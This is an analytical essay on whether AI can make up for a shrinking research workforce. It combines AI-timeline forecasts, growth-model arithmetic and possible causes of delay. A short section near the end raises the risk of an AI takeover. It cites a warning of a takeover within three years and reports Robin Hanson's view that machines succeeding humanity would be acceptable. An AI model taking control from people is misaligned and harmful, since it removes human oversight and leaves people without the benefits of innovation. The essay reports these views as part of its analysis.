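Forecasts for broader milestones give later dates, and many were made earlier. The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 people in October 2023. Taken together, they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This implies a slightly under 50% chance that machines will not reach that milestone by 2050. In the survey a year earlier,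 the 50% date was 2060.

The wording of the question made a large difference. The 50% date was 2116 when the question was about fully automating all *occupations* instead of all tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Many respondents evidently hadn't formed a consistent view, and none had seen the systems of the past three years.

Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus shortened their timelines much more. In 2020, their average forecast put general AI about 50 years away. By December 2024, they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2031, according to Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). To count as general AI, a system has to pass several tests, including assembling a complicated model car, but it doesn't have to be able to do original research.

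More recent panels are also cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. The experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI can compress years of research into days or weeks.

Among the sceptics, Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025) that automating all remote work would take about 20 years. Remote work includes nearly all research that people do at a computer. A median of 2045 probably implies a chance of around 40% that this happens after 2050. Erdil argued that people underestimate how many different abilities a job requires, and that AI will need far more computing power and data to acquire them all.

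Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. Their argument is more convincing for hospitals and factories than for research at AI companies, which already use AI agents all day.

### Why the dates are so far apart

The forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different achievements. AI research is unusually easy to automate because it is done on computers, software can measure its results, and the companies doing it have a strong incentive to automate it. Historians and economists also work at computers, but software can't check most of their conclusions. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow and instruments to become available, and automating their work requires building robots and laboratories as well as training models.

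A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, expect AI to do most AI research by 2028 and most laboratory science only in the 2040s. The two dates are linked, though, because AI that can do AI research can work on its own weaknesses, including poor judgement and poor control of robots.

AI Futures and Todd extend measured trends, while surveys collect opinions, often from people who have spent little time on the question. Recent events allow a rough comparison of the two methods.

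AI has progressed much faster than survey respondents expected, at least in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to take more than ten years to solve a problem like the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. In late 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and a solution to another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

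Trend-based forecasts have been somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. With an error of that size, progress forecast to take two years would take about three.

This record favours extrapolating trends to forecast work that a computer can check. It is less informative about judgement and laboratory work, which have no comparable trend. Forecasts there have to rely on opinion, and the dates in opinions from before 2026 should be moved substantially earlier.

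### Combined estimates

The table combines these forecasts into rough estimates for three milestones. "Most" means throughout that AI does nearly all the tasks, though people may still be useful for a few. The medians and late tails are judgements, because few forecasters publish probabilities for dates after 2050.

For AI research, the median is later than the AI Futures Project's date because companies' internal records lag behind METR's tests and because governments or companies may deliberately slow development. The median for other desk research is several years later still, to allow time for AI to learn judgement in fields where feedback is slow. Laboratory science comes last, and its date is the least certain because it depends on how quickly people build automated laboratories and how much experimental work robots can do. All three medians fall before the number of human researchers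 is likely to peak, in the 2050s or 2060s.

| Milestone | Relevant forecasts | Median | Chance of arriving after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | AI Futures Project (November 2026): 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's goal (September 2026): March 2028 | 2029 | 5% |
| AI does most research that needs only a computer | Erdil (April 2025): about 2045 for all remote work | 2033 | 10% |
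| AI and robots do most laboratory science | Survey of AI researchers (October 2023): 2047 for every task | 2042 | 30% |

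## How much AI would it take to replace the missing researchers?

If the research workforce shrinks by 1% a year for 50 years, AI can make up the loss by doing about 40% of the work. That is far less than AI would have to do to cause explosive growth, which is what most of the debate about AI and research concerns. It helps to keep three targets apart:

- *Constant research input.* AI does the work of the researchers who are no longer there, so effective research input stays at its present level.
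- *Growing research input.* Effective research input keeps rising by 4% a year, as in the earlier worked example, so technology keeps improving by about 1.25% a year.
- *Explosive growth.* Progress becomes many times faster than ever before. Economists often use the term for growth in world output of 30% a year or more.

The slowdown comes more from the number of researchers no longer growing than from its decline, so most of it would still happen if AI only kept research input constant. To keep discovery at its present pace, AI also has to do the work of the extra researchers the world would have needed even without the decline.

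### The basic calculation

Suppose AI takes over a share f of the time that researchers now spend on their work, and they move to the tasks that are left. Each project then needs only 1 − f as much human time, so output per researcher rises by a factor of

1/(1 − f)

If AI does half the work, each researcher gets twice as much done. A workforce that shrinks by 1% a year takes 69 years to halve, so automating half the work offsets 69 years of decline.

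Keeping research input growing at 4% a year is a much harder target. After 50 years, input has to be 1.04^50 = 7.1 times its starting level, while a workforce shrinking by 1% a year has fallen to 0.99^50 = 0.605 of its original size. Output per researcher therefore has to rise by a factor of 7.1/0.605, or almost 12, so AI would have to do about 91% of the work.

| Share of research time automated | Output per researcher | Years of 1% decline this offsets | Years of 4% growth this allows despite the decline |
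|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 10 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.3 times | 29 | 6 |
| 50% | 2 times | 69 | 14 |
| 75% | 4 times | 138 | 28 |
| 90% | 10 times | 229 | 47 |
| 99% | 100 times | 458 | 93 |

In reality, the workforce will probably keep growing for some time. For research input to grow by 4% a year, the world would need the equivalent of 28 million researchers by 2050 and 75 million by 2075, up from 11 million today. The next table shows how much of that work AI would have to do under each of the earlier research-intensity scenarios.

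| Research intensity | Researchers in 2050 and 2075 | AI's share in 2050 | AI's share in 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same everywhere | 10.5 million, 9 million | 63% | 88% |
| China catches up, and the rest of the world doubles its intensity by 2075 | 17 million, 16 million | 40% | 79% |
| China catches up, and the rest of the world reaches China's present intensity by 2075 | 19 million, 24 million | 33% | 68% |

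Keeping research input at today's level would require automating only 18% of research by 2075 in the first scenario and none in the other two. But to keep input growing at 4%, AI would have to do two-thirds of the work even with 24 million researchers.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation depends heavily on people moving to the tasks AI can't do. Suppose every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and the people whose work AI takes over leave research. Output then doesn't rise, because the number of people doing the other tasks hasn't grown. A programmer in a biology laboratory can't start growing cell cultures right away. But over several decades the whole workforce turns over, and new researchers can train for whatever work is left.

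People also have to check what AI produces, which often takes more than a quarter of the time AI saves. If checking always takes a quarter of the time saved, AI has to do 53% of research instead of 40% to offset 50 years of 1% decline. Keeping 4% growth going for 50 years becomes impossible, because even if AI did everything except the checking, output per researcher would rise only fourfold, which is enough for 28 years of that growth.

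The speed of the decline matters less. If the number of researchers falls by 2% a year, roughly what East Asian birth rates would eventually cause, AI would have to do 64% of the work after 50 years to hold research input constant, and 95% to keep it growing by 4% a year.

Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find already includes the help researchers got from computers and other new tools, so AI offsets a shrinking workforce only to the extent that it automates research faster than earlier tools did.

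### When the slowest task limits the whole

Research tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The 1/(1 − f) formula already assumes the strictest version of this, because it counts only the human time that AI frees.

Economists measure how well one task can make up for another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, it can't at all. At σ = 1, the bottleneck disappears, because enough of one input can make up for a scarcity of any other. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use σ = 0.3. In their type of model, if AI's output on automated tasks is unlimited and people move to the rest, output per researcher rises by a factor of

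(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

The table shows the share of researchers' work that AI has to take over for different values of σ. The first two targets cover 50 years in which the workforce shrinks by 1% a year. The last column assumes that research effort has to rise 600-fold, an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse explained later in this section.

| σ | Constant research input | 4% growth in research input | A century of progress in a decade |
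|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 82% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 71% | 95.9% |

The basic calculation may therefore overstate the effect of bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical one corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But these estimates come from differences between the people in research teams, so they may not apply to machines.

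How severe bottlenecks look depends on how large a speedup is needed. In one of Benjamin Jones's examples, AI takes over no human tasks but becomes infinitely good at half of what research machines already do, and research speeds up by just 44%. Jones uses this to show that even unlimited intelligence achieves little when it covers few tasks. Yet a 44% gain would offset 36 years of 1% annual decline in the number of researchers. If AI with unlimited ability also took over a quarter of human tasks, the maximum gain in Jones's model would be fourfold. If it took over 90% of them, the maximum would be 225-fold.

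History supports the same conclusion. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. People have not become 100 million times more productive, and the US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year. This is good evidence against expecting explosive growth from one very fast machine. But the world needs only steady growth to avoid a demographic slowdown, and automation has a good record of supplying it.

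Jones and Tonetti estimate that US private businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had taken over no further tasks after 1950. With σ = 0.1 instead of 0.3, the figure is 57%. These numbers are rough because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when.

#### How fast would automation have to go?

Under the basic formula, the share of research that needs people has to shrink by 1% a year to offset a 1% annual decline in researchers. For research input to grow by 4% a year despite that decline, the share has to shrink by 4.8% a year.

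These rates come on top of the automation already in the baseline. In US private business, according to Jones and Tonetti, the share of tasks that need people has been shrinking by about 1.7% a year. If the same is true of research, that rate would have to rise to about 2.7% a year to keep research input constant and about 6.5% to keep it growing. Their scenario based on the computer industry starts at 4%, fast enough to replace the missing researchers but not to keep discovery at its present pace.

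Meeting these targets requires more capable AI, not just cheaper AI. If a system can do only half of a chemist's job, chemists still have to do the other half, no matter how many cheap copies of the system are running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology, which lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

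*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks, if automation spreads through research tasks fast enough.

### Experiments, trials, judgement and adoption

A 12-week drug trial takes 12 weeks however many researchers there are, and AI can't shorten it. But a smaller workforce can run fewer trials at the same time. To keep as many trials going as before, AI has to take over enough paperwork and analysis for the remaining doctors, nurses and technicians to run them.

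About a third of R&D spending goes to machines, materials, buildings and other non-staff costs. The world already has laboratories for 11 million researchers, so it doesn't need more laboratories to keep research input constant, but it would need many more to increase that input by 4% a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a way to put numbers on this. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they treat research effort as a mixture of thinking, with a weight of 0.7, and physical inputs, with a weight of 0.3:

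research effort = C^0.7 · P^0.3

C is thinking by people and AI, and P is physical work and equipment. If P stays constant, C has to grow by about 5.7% a year for research effort to grow by 4%. After 50 years with a shrinking workforce, AI has to do 96% of the thinking, compared with 91% if C grew by 4% a year. If P shrinks by 1% a year along with the workforce, AI has to do 51% of the thinking after 50 years to hold research effort constant, compared with 40% if P stays constant.

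This formula is generous because it assumes better thinking can make up for missing experiments. That is reasonable in materials science, where a simulation can sometimes replace a test, but much less so in a trial that needs a fixed number of patients. Suppose AI can do only the desk work in a laboratory science, and desk work is half the job. By the basic calculation, AI could offset 69 years of decline in that field, but it could keep research input growing by 4% a year for only 14 years before the field needed robots or more people.

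Judgement about what to test is one of Charles Jones's weak links, and it could become a bottleneck even in work that needs no laboratory. If choosing and judging projects takes 10% of researchers' time and AI never learns to do it, output per researcher can rise at most tenfold. That would still allow 47 years of 4% annual growth in research input.

Discoveries also have to reach the firms that can use them. EIG, an American think tank, suggests two possible reasons why research no longer raises growth as much as it did: ideas spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest, and demographic change has made the economy less dynamic. More research by AI wouldn't directly solve either problem.

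A constant delay in adoption doesn't reduce growth, because firms that are always ten years behind still advance by one year every year. Growth slows if the delay lengthens. If firms went from ten to fifteen years behind over 25 years, the technology they use would advance by only 20 years in that time. Growth of 1.25% a year in discovery would become growth of 1% a year in the technology firms use.

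### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will do far more than replace the missing researchers. They expect that once AI can do almost all the thinking in research, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress within a decade.

They estimate that each year AI models become about 10 times as efficient to run and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers the world could run therefore grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by at most 4%.

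They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on growth rates of 2,400% and 4% a year. AI effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human effort about every 18 years, so the gap in doubling times is smaller but still roughly 80-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then use the idea production function, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, to calculate how much research effort a century in a decade would take:

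1. To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75) = 21.5.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, that multiplies it by 29.
3. Together, these make an increase of about 620 times, or roughly one doubling a year.

Even their conservative scenario far exceeds this. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. In their model, that would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

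#### How they deal with the limits

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accounts for physical limits. If physical inputs don't grow, the 620-fold increase becomes about 7,400-fold under the formula above for thinking and physical inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far below 10 million.

Experiments that must be done in sequence are a bigger problem for their argument. In a footnote, they try an equation in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same small amount. A 10 million-fold increase in effort then raises technology growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is still more than ten times as fast, but the equation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear once this is included.

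They give several reasons to expect very fast progress anyway. AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the best possible experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Overall progress is also an average across fields, so rapid advances in fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slower ones in particle physics and medicine.

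Benjamin Jones disagrees with the average that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. He describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow-moving industries then hold back the economy. When software becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements raise living standards less. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in a footnote that a sector can shrink in this way. Their average is reasonable for counting discoveries, but Jones has the better argument about living standards.

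Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a third of GDP and nothing else changed. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, GDP would rise by only 18%. The gain could be larger, because this calculation doesn't let people move to other work.

Even economists who emphasise bottlenecks can foresee very fast growth. In the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 if all machines improve as quickly as computers have. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13%, and argues for at least 30% because AI will automate tasks sooner than they assume. Any of these rates would be several times today's, and making up for a shrinking workforce would take much less.

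### Simulations in which AI only assists people

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira are much more pessimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (2024). They simulated three ways AI could help researchers and found that growth would explode only with very specific, and perhaps unlikely, parameter values. AI doesn't take over a researcher's whole job in any of their models, because they regarded AI with human-level general ability as science fiction.

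Almeida and colleagues' central model has two kinds of knowledge, ordinary technology and AI algorithms. Researchers produce both, and progress in each kind makes researchers working on the other more productive. With the population growing by 1% a year, ordinary knowledge eventually grows by 1.6% a year and algorithms by 5.2%. With the population shrinking by 1% a year, they report growth rates of -1.6% and -5.2%, which would mean that existing knowledge is lost.

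Those negative figures can't be right, because the model's equations for the growth of knowledge multiply positive quantities and so always give a positive result. The formula for steady growth doesn't apply when the workforce keeps shrinking. Growth in the model would instead fall towards zero, as in Jones's "Empty Planet".

Another of their simulations is more useful because it follows the equations year by year. It uses projections in which US population growth falls from 0.5% a year to −1% by the end of the century. Both kinds of knowledge grow very quickly at first and then slow down. At the end of the century, with the population shrinking, ordinary knowledge is still growing by 2.6% a year and algorithms by 9%.

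In these results, then, AI can offset a shrinking workforce, at least for this century. Growth of 2.6% is about twice the rate in the worked example, but the exact figure is unreliable because it depends on rough estimates of how much of each kind of knowledge exists today. Growth is also still slowing at the end of the period, so in this model AI that only assists people delays the slowdown without preventing it.

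Halving one number in the model could also make growth take off instead of settling down, even with a shrinking population. The outcome depends on how fast both kinds of knowledge get harder to find. Almeida and colleagues use 3.1 for ordinary knowledge and 0.4 for algorithms, and 0.8 for the returns to research effort in each. Growth settles down if the product of the first two numbers exceeds the square of the third, and 3.1 × 0.4 = 1.24 is greater than 0.8² = 0.64. If the 0.4 were 0.2, the product would be 0.62, which is below 0.64. The 0.4 comes from research on semiconductors, and nobody knows whether it is right for AI algorithms.

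*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a newer growth model that doesn't simulate AI. In that model, productivity and output can outpace a declining population if research raises productivity strongly enough.

### Could a shrinking population hold back computing power?

AI runs on chips and electricity, which people have to produce and pay for. Companies need computing power to train models, run them and test new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several ways a shortage of computing power could slow AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether a large number of AI researchers could make up for scarce computing power. If they could not, the supply of chips would limit how fast AI improves itself.

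Much less computing power would be enough to replace the missing researchers. After 50 years of decline at 1% a year, AI would have to do the work of just over 4 million people to keep research input at today's level, and of about 70 million to bring it to the level it would have reached by growing 4% a year. If doing one person's work took one kilowatt around the clock, doing the work of 70 million would take 70 gigawatts, about 2% of the electricity the world generates now.

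The number of chips needed may also fall over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the price of running a model that reaches a given score on a broad test of knowledge fell about 500-fold in less than three years. Once AI can do a research task, later models can usually do it with fewer chips.

A smaller economy would still have less to spend on chips. If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year and productivity grows by 1.25%, total output and the money available for data centres hardly grow. New chips have recently provided about 35% more computing power per dollar each year, so even a constant budget would buy more and more. But that improvement also depends on ever more research, so chips would improve more slowly unless AI took over much of this work.

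Advanced chips also come mainly from Taiwan and South Korea, which have some of the lowest birth rates in the world. Losing workers there would raise costs and might delay new factories. But the industry employs a small part of the workforce and can offer higher wages or build elsewhere, so a staff shortage is unlikely to stop production.

Over the very long run, the size of the economy could matter more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research takes a fixed share of economic output, so a smaller economy does less of it. They combine the feedback from automation to growth in a single number, Φ (phi). If Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate

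g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Based on the record of US private business, Φ is 0.95. With the population growing by 1% a year, as they assume throughout, growth would very slowly approach 19% a year. With a constant population, it would eventually fall to zero. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, Φ is about 2, and growth accelerates even without population growth.

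The boundary between these outcomes, Φ = 1, is close to the historical rate of automation. By their approximation, Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × the automation rate)/3%, where the automation rate is how fast the share of tasks that need people shrinks. Φ reaches 1 at a rate of about 1.75% a year, barely above the 1.7% in US private business. With slightly faster automation, a constant population could therefore sustain growth indefinitely, as long as the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking towards zero.

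## Is the slowdown a danger only if AI stalls?

Largely yes, but fewer researchers would also hold back discovery if AI kept improving at most research tasks and never learned to do the last few. The usual argument goes like this:

1. A shortage of researchers won't slow innovation much until around the middle of the century.
2. AI will be able to do most research before then.
3. Research by AI can replace research by people.
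4. Falling birth rates therefore threaten innovation only if AI stalls.

### Who accepts the argument and who doesn't

The blogger Scott Alexander made a strong version of the argument that the slowdown is a danger only if AI stalls in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022). Alexander wrote that "2100 is not a real year", because some technology will probably have transformed the world beyond prediction by then. Alexander considered AI the most likely, followed by genetic engineering for higher intelligence, and put the chance of getting neither at 5–10%.

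Alexander also gave a reason for calm that doesn't involve AI. Because ideas get harder to find, science would slow to about 10% of today's pace over a century if the number of researchers stopped growing. A 30% fall in population would then lower that to 7%, a further drop that Alexander finds hard to worry about. Jones's equation gives a milder slowdown, to a quarter of the starting rate after a century.

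The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, considers three futures: AI progress slows dramatically, robots with human-level intelligence take over almost every job, or AI becomes superintelligent. Sumner thinks nobody can forecast birth rates, or much else, once AI dominates the economy. But Sumner also thinks governments shouldn't borrow on the assumption that AI will make everyone rich, and compares this to counting on a lottery win.

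Robin Hanson accepts that AI could replace the missing people but doubts that it will arrive in time. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, his default forecast is an economic decline and a pause in innovation that start in about 40 years and last several centuries. He thinks human-level AI is unlikely to arrive before the decline starts. Hanson and Alexander therefore disagree about when AI will arrive, but hardly at all about what it would do for innovation.

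Dean Spears, who wrote *After the Spike* with Michael Geruso, argued in an interview with the economics writer James Pethokoukis that AI may make scientists more important, because many technologies have helped people do their work instead of replacing them.

### The slowdown starts before the population peaks

People often compare AI forecasts with the date when the world's population will peak. In *How much does global population decline matter?* (Greenberg, 2025), Spears says the UN projects that the world's fertility rate will reach two in 2064 and the population will peak in 2084. Almost any AI forecast looks early compared with those dates.

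But the population is a poor guide to when discovery will slow, because the number of researchers is probably already growing too slowly to sustain the current pace of discovery.

The slowdown does little damage early on, though. In the earlier scenario where China catches up and the rest of the world doubles its research intensity, technology in 2050 would be about 4% below the level it would have reached with steady growth. By 2033, the median date for AI to do most research that needs only a computer, the loss would be about 0.3%. The argument gets the start of the slowdown wrong, but this makes little difference if AI automates research within a couple of decades.

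### Does AI add to researchers or multiply them?

Spears told Pethokoukis that if AI makes people more productive, having fewer people is an even bigger loss. This is correct for AI that works as an assistant. How much it matters depends on which of two forms AI's help takes, where H is the number of human researchers:

- *AI multiplies what people do.* Effective research input is H/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work that AI does. If H halves, research input halves too, whatever the value of f, as long as people still have to do something.
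- *AI works on its own.* Effective research input is H + M, where M is the work of AI systems that need no human help. If M is nine times H, halving H lowers research input by only 5%.

AI raises research input tenfold in both cases if f is 90% in the first and M is nine times H in the second. Losing half the researchers would then cut research input by 50% in the first case but only 5% in the second.

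AI today does some research largely on its own and also multiplies the work of human researchers. When OpenAI gave a model thousands of open problems in mathematics, it worked largely on its own. At Google DeepMind, people still had to steer or contribute to most code changes, so AI was multiplying their work. *Which matters more for the economy — babies or robots?*, an article from the news site Vox, reports that researchers don't yet know whether AI will mostly complement workers or replace them.

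Even AI that only multiplies human work can leave the world better off than it is now. If the number of researchers fell from 11 million to 9 million and AI did half the work, research input would equal that of 18 million people today. Spears rejects this kind of comparison because it treats some amount of progress as "good enough", when any progress that people could have made and didn't is a loss. That is a fair reason to want more people, but it applies to a population of any size, including today's, so it doesn't show that a shrinking population is a danger to progress.

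The claim that the slowdown is a danger only if AI stalls is only about innovation. Spears also believes that additional good lives are valuable in themselves, and no forecast about AI is relevant to that belief.

### What if AI gets stuck at 90%?

Lindsey (2023) argued in *Technological progress vs. diminishing returns* that AI could remove the limit population sets on research, because companies could manufacture as many researchers as they wanted. If some tasks still required people, explosive growth would be impossible, but Lindsey thought innovation might still escape this limit.

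That works only if the share of research that needs people keeps shrinking. Jones's formula for the ceiling on technology shows what happens if it doesn't. Suppose AI takes over some share of research immediately, that share never changes afterwards, and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, the world can expect this much further progress:

| Share of research that AI does | All future progress, in years at the old rate |
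|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| 50% | 68 |
| 90% | 105 |
| 99% | 162 |

If AI did 90% of research forever, the total would roughly double but still be limited. Few people would call this an AI stall, because models could keep getting cheaper and better at tasks they already did.

But the problem would be distant. If AI's share jumped to 90% overnight, technology would at first grow by about 7% a year, and that rate would take 24 years to fall back to 1.25%.

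If AI did everything, there would be no such limit. This is why economists can reach opposite conclusions from nearly the same equations. GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* contrasts a paper in which automation can make growth infinite with one that uses a similar framework but finds that a falling population leads to an economic dead end.

### Fewer customers

All of this assumes that innovation is slow because there are too few researchers. An episode of the podcast Epoch After Hours describes different models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which companies innovate only if a patent or trade secret gives them a temporary monopoly to earn back what they spent. In these models, AI lowers the cost of research, but a shrinking population lowers the sales that pay for it.

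If the number of customers and the cost of developing a product both halve, the product is as profitable as before. AI will probably cut the cost of desk research by much more than half, so a smaller market is a serious problem only where other costs stay high. Spears's mother had to travel to a larger city for treatment of a rare cancer, he told Greenberg, because smaller places have too few patients to support a specialist. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 8,000 patients today. In a world of 2 billion people it would have 2,000, and AI can't increase the number available for a drug trial. But Spears estimates that a world with today's American birth rate would take about 300 years to shrink that far.

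### Slow adoption

AI might be able to do most research long before people let it. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an economic historian, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that computers and the internet should have produced a huge and lasting rise in productivity growth, because they gave scientists access to the world's stored knowledge and connected the best of them to each other. The rise lasted only about a decade, mostly in the United States. Lindsey (2026), in *The future of innovation, with Andrew McAfee*, likewise stresses how much trial and error it takes for a new technology to spread.

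This history is a good reason to expect a delay between AI's discoveries and higher living standards. It is weaker evidence about research itself, because scientists who used computers still did nearly all of the thinking.

Adoption would have to be very slow to undermine the argument. Factories took about forty years to switch from steam to electric motors. If research institutes took that long to hand desk research over to AI, they would finish around 2073, probably after the number of human researchers had peaked. A delay of ten years seems more likely, since scientists already use AI and laboratories compete to publish first. Drug regulators and hospitals will probably be slower.

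### A catastrophe after AI takes over research

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy chip factories and data centres, or the trade and power supplies that keep them running. If AI had been doing 90% of research, research input would immediately fall by 90%. With λ at 0.75, technology growth would fall by 82%.

If AI automated research and later became unavailable, the world would depend on human researchers again. After decades of population decline there would be fewer of them, and many would never have practised the tasks that AI had been doing. The shortage of people would slow the recovery even though AI had succeeded. Training some people in work that AI already does better would reduce this risk at low cost.

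### Worlds where AI takes control

The argument is also no longer reassuring if AI succeeds too well. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported this in *'Sock puppets'*.

After an AI takeover, innovation might go faster than ever, but the number of human researchers would no longer affect it and people might not benefit from it. Population decline would still be harmless to innovation unless AI stalls. Anyone who cites rapid AI progress as a reason not to worry about birth rates therefore has more reason to take the risk of a takeover seriously.

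Hanson is unusual in finding such a future acceptable. He thinks of AI as humanity's descendants, according to Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. On that view, a civilisation of machines that keeps innovating would avoid the pause he fears.

### What could delay AI for decades?

The median date for AI that does most desk research is 2033, so it would have to be delayed by roughly twenty years to arrive after 2050. For laboratory science the median is 2042, so a ten-year delay would be enough.

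#### A technical plateau

A plateau is more likely in judgement and physical work than in work that a computer can check. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid robot. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). That is far too unreliable for a laboratory, though it is an early result.

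Driverless cars show how long it can take to finish automating a physical task. A robot car from Stanford won a 132-mile desert race in 2005. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week, but in November 2026 the company paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States after several cars entered a construction closure, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Robot laboratories could well take another twenty years.

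#### Slower growth in computing power

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and now grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms make AI about six times as efficient each year. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in chip capacity, that increases what the world's chips can do 15-fold a year. If chip capacity stopped growing, only the sixfold gain from algorithms would remain, and progress would be about two-thirds as fast on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to measure AI's progress. If a shortage of chips for experiments also cut the gain from algorithms to 2.4-fold a year, progress would run at a third of its present speed, and AI would do most desk research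 around 2046 instead of 2033.

This is a harsh assumption, because chip sales are still growing quickly. But it shows that a complete end to growth in computing power could delay AI by more than a decade without stopping it.

#### Loss of finance

Investors became nervous in late 2026. The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*.

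A crash could bankrupt some AI companies and halt many data centres, but past crashes suggest it would delay AI by years, not decades. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value after 2000 and took fifteen years to return to its peak, yet internet use grew throughout. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but recovered within about ten years both times. AI companies also now have large revenues, which their predecessors lacked.

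#### Local opposition to data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on them in ten states, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Companies can build in other towns or abroad, so local opposition mainly adds cost and a year or two of planning. A national ban would do more, but it could stop AI's progress for decades only if other countries copied it.

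#### War

A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips. Replacement factories would take perhaps five years to build, and longer to match Taiwan's output. Existing chips would keep working, and governments at war would spend more on AI. The Pentagon already wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines* (December 2026). So a regional war might delay AI by five to ten years. A large nuclear war could delay it by many decades and kill a large share of the world's researchers.

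Apart from nuclear war and a plateau in physical work, none of these causes seems likely to hold AI back until 2060 by itself. A combination could, for instance if investors lost confidence just as governments banned new data centres.

### Short waits and long pauses

Governments could also stop AI on purpose. Proposals to slow AI down differ greatly in how long they would delay it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

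If companies built a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait each time would stretch the cycle to nine months and slow progress to two-thirds of its former speed. The median date for AI to do most AI research would move from 2029 to 2030, and the median date for it to do most other desk research would move from 2033 to 2036. The delay for laboratory science would probably be shorter, because engineers could keep building robots during each wait. Delaying the date for AI research from 2029 to 2060 would take about 125 such waits in a row.

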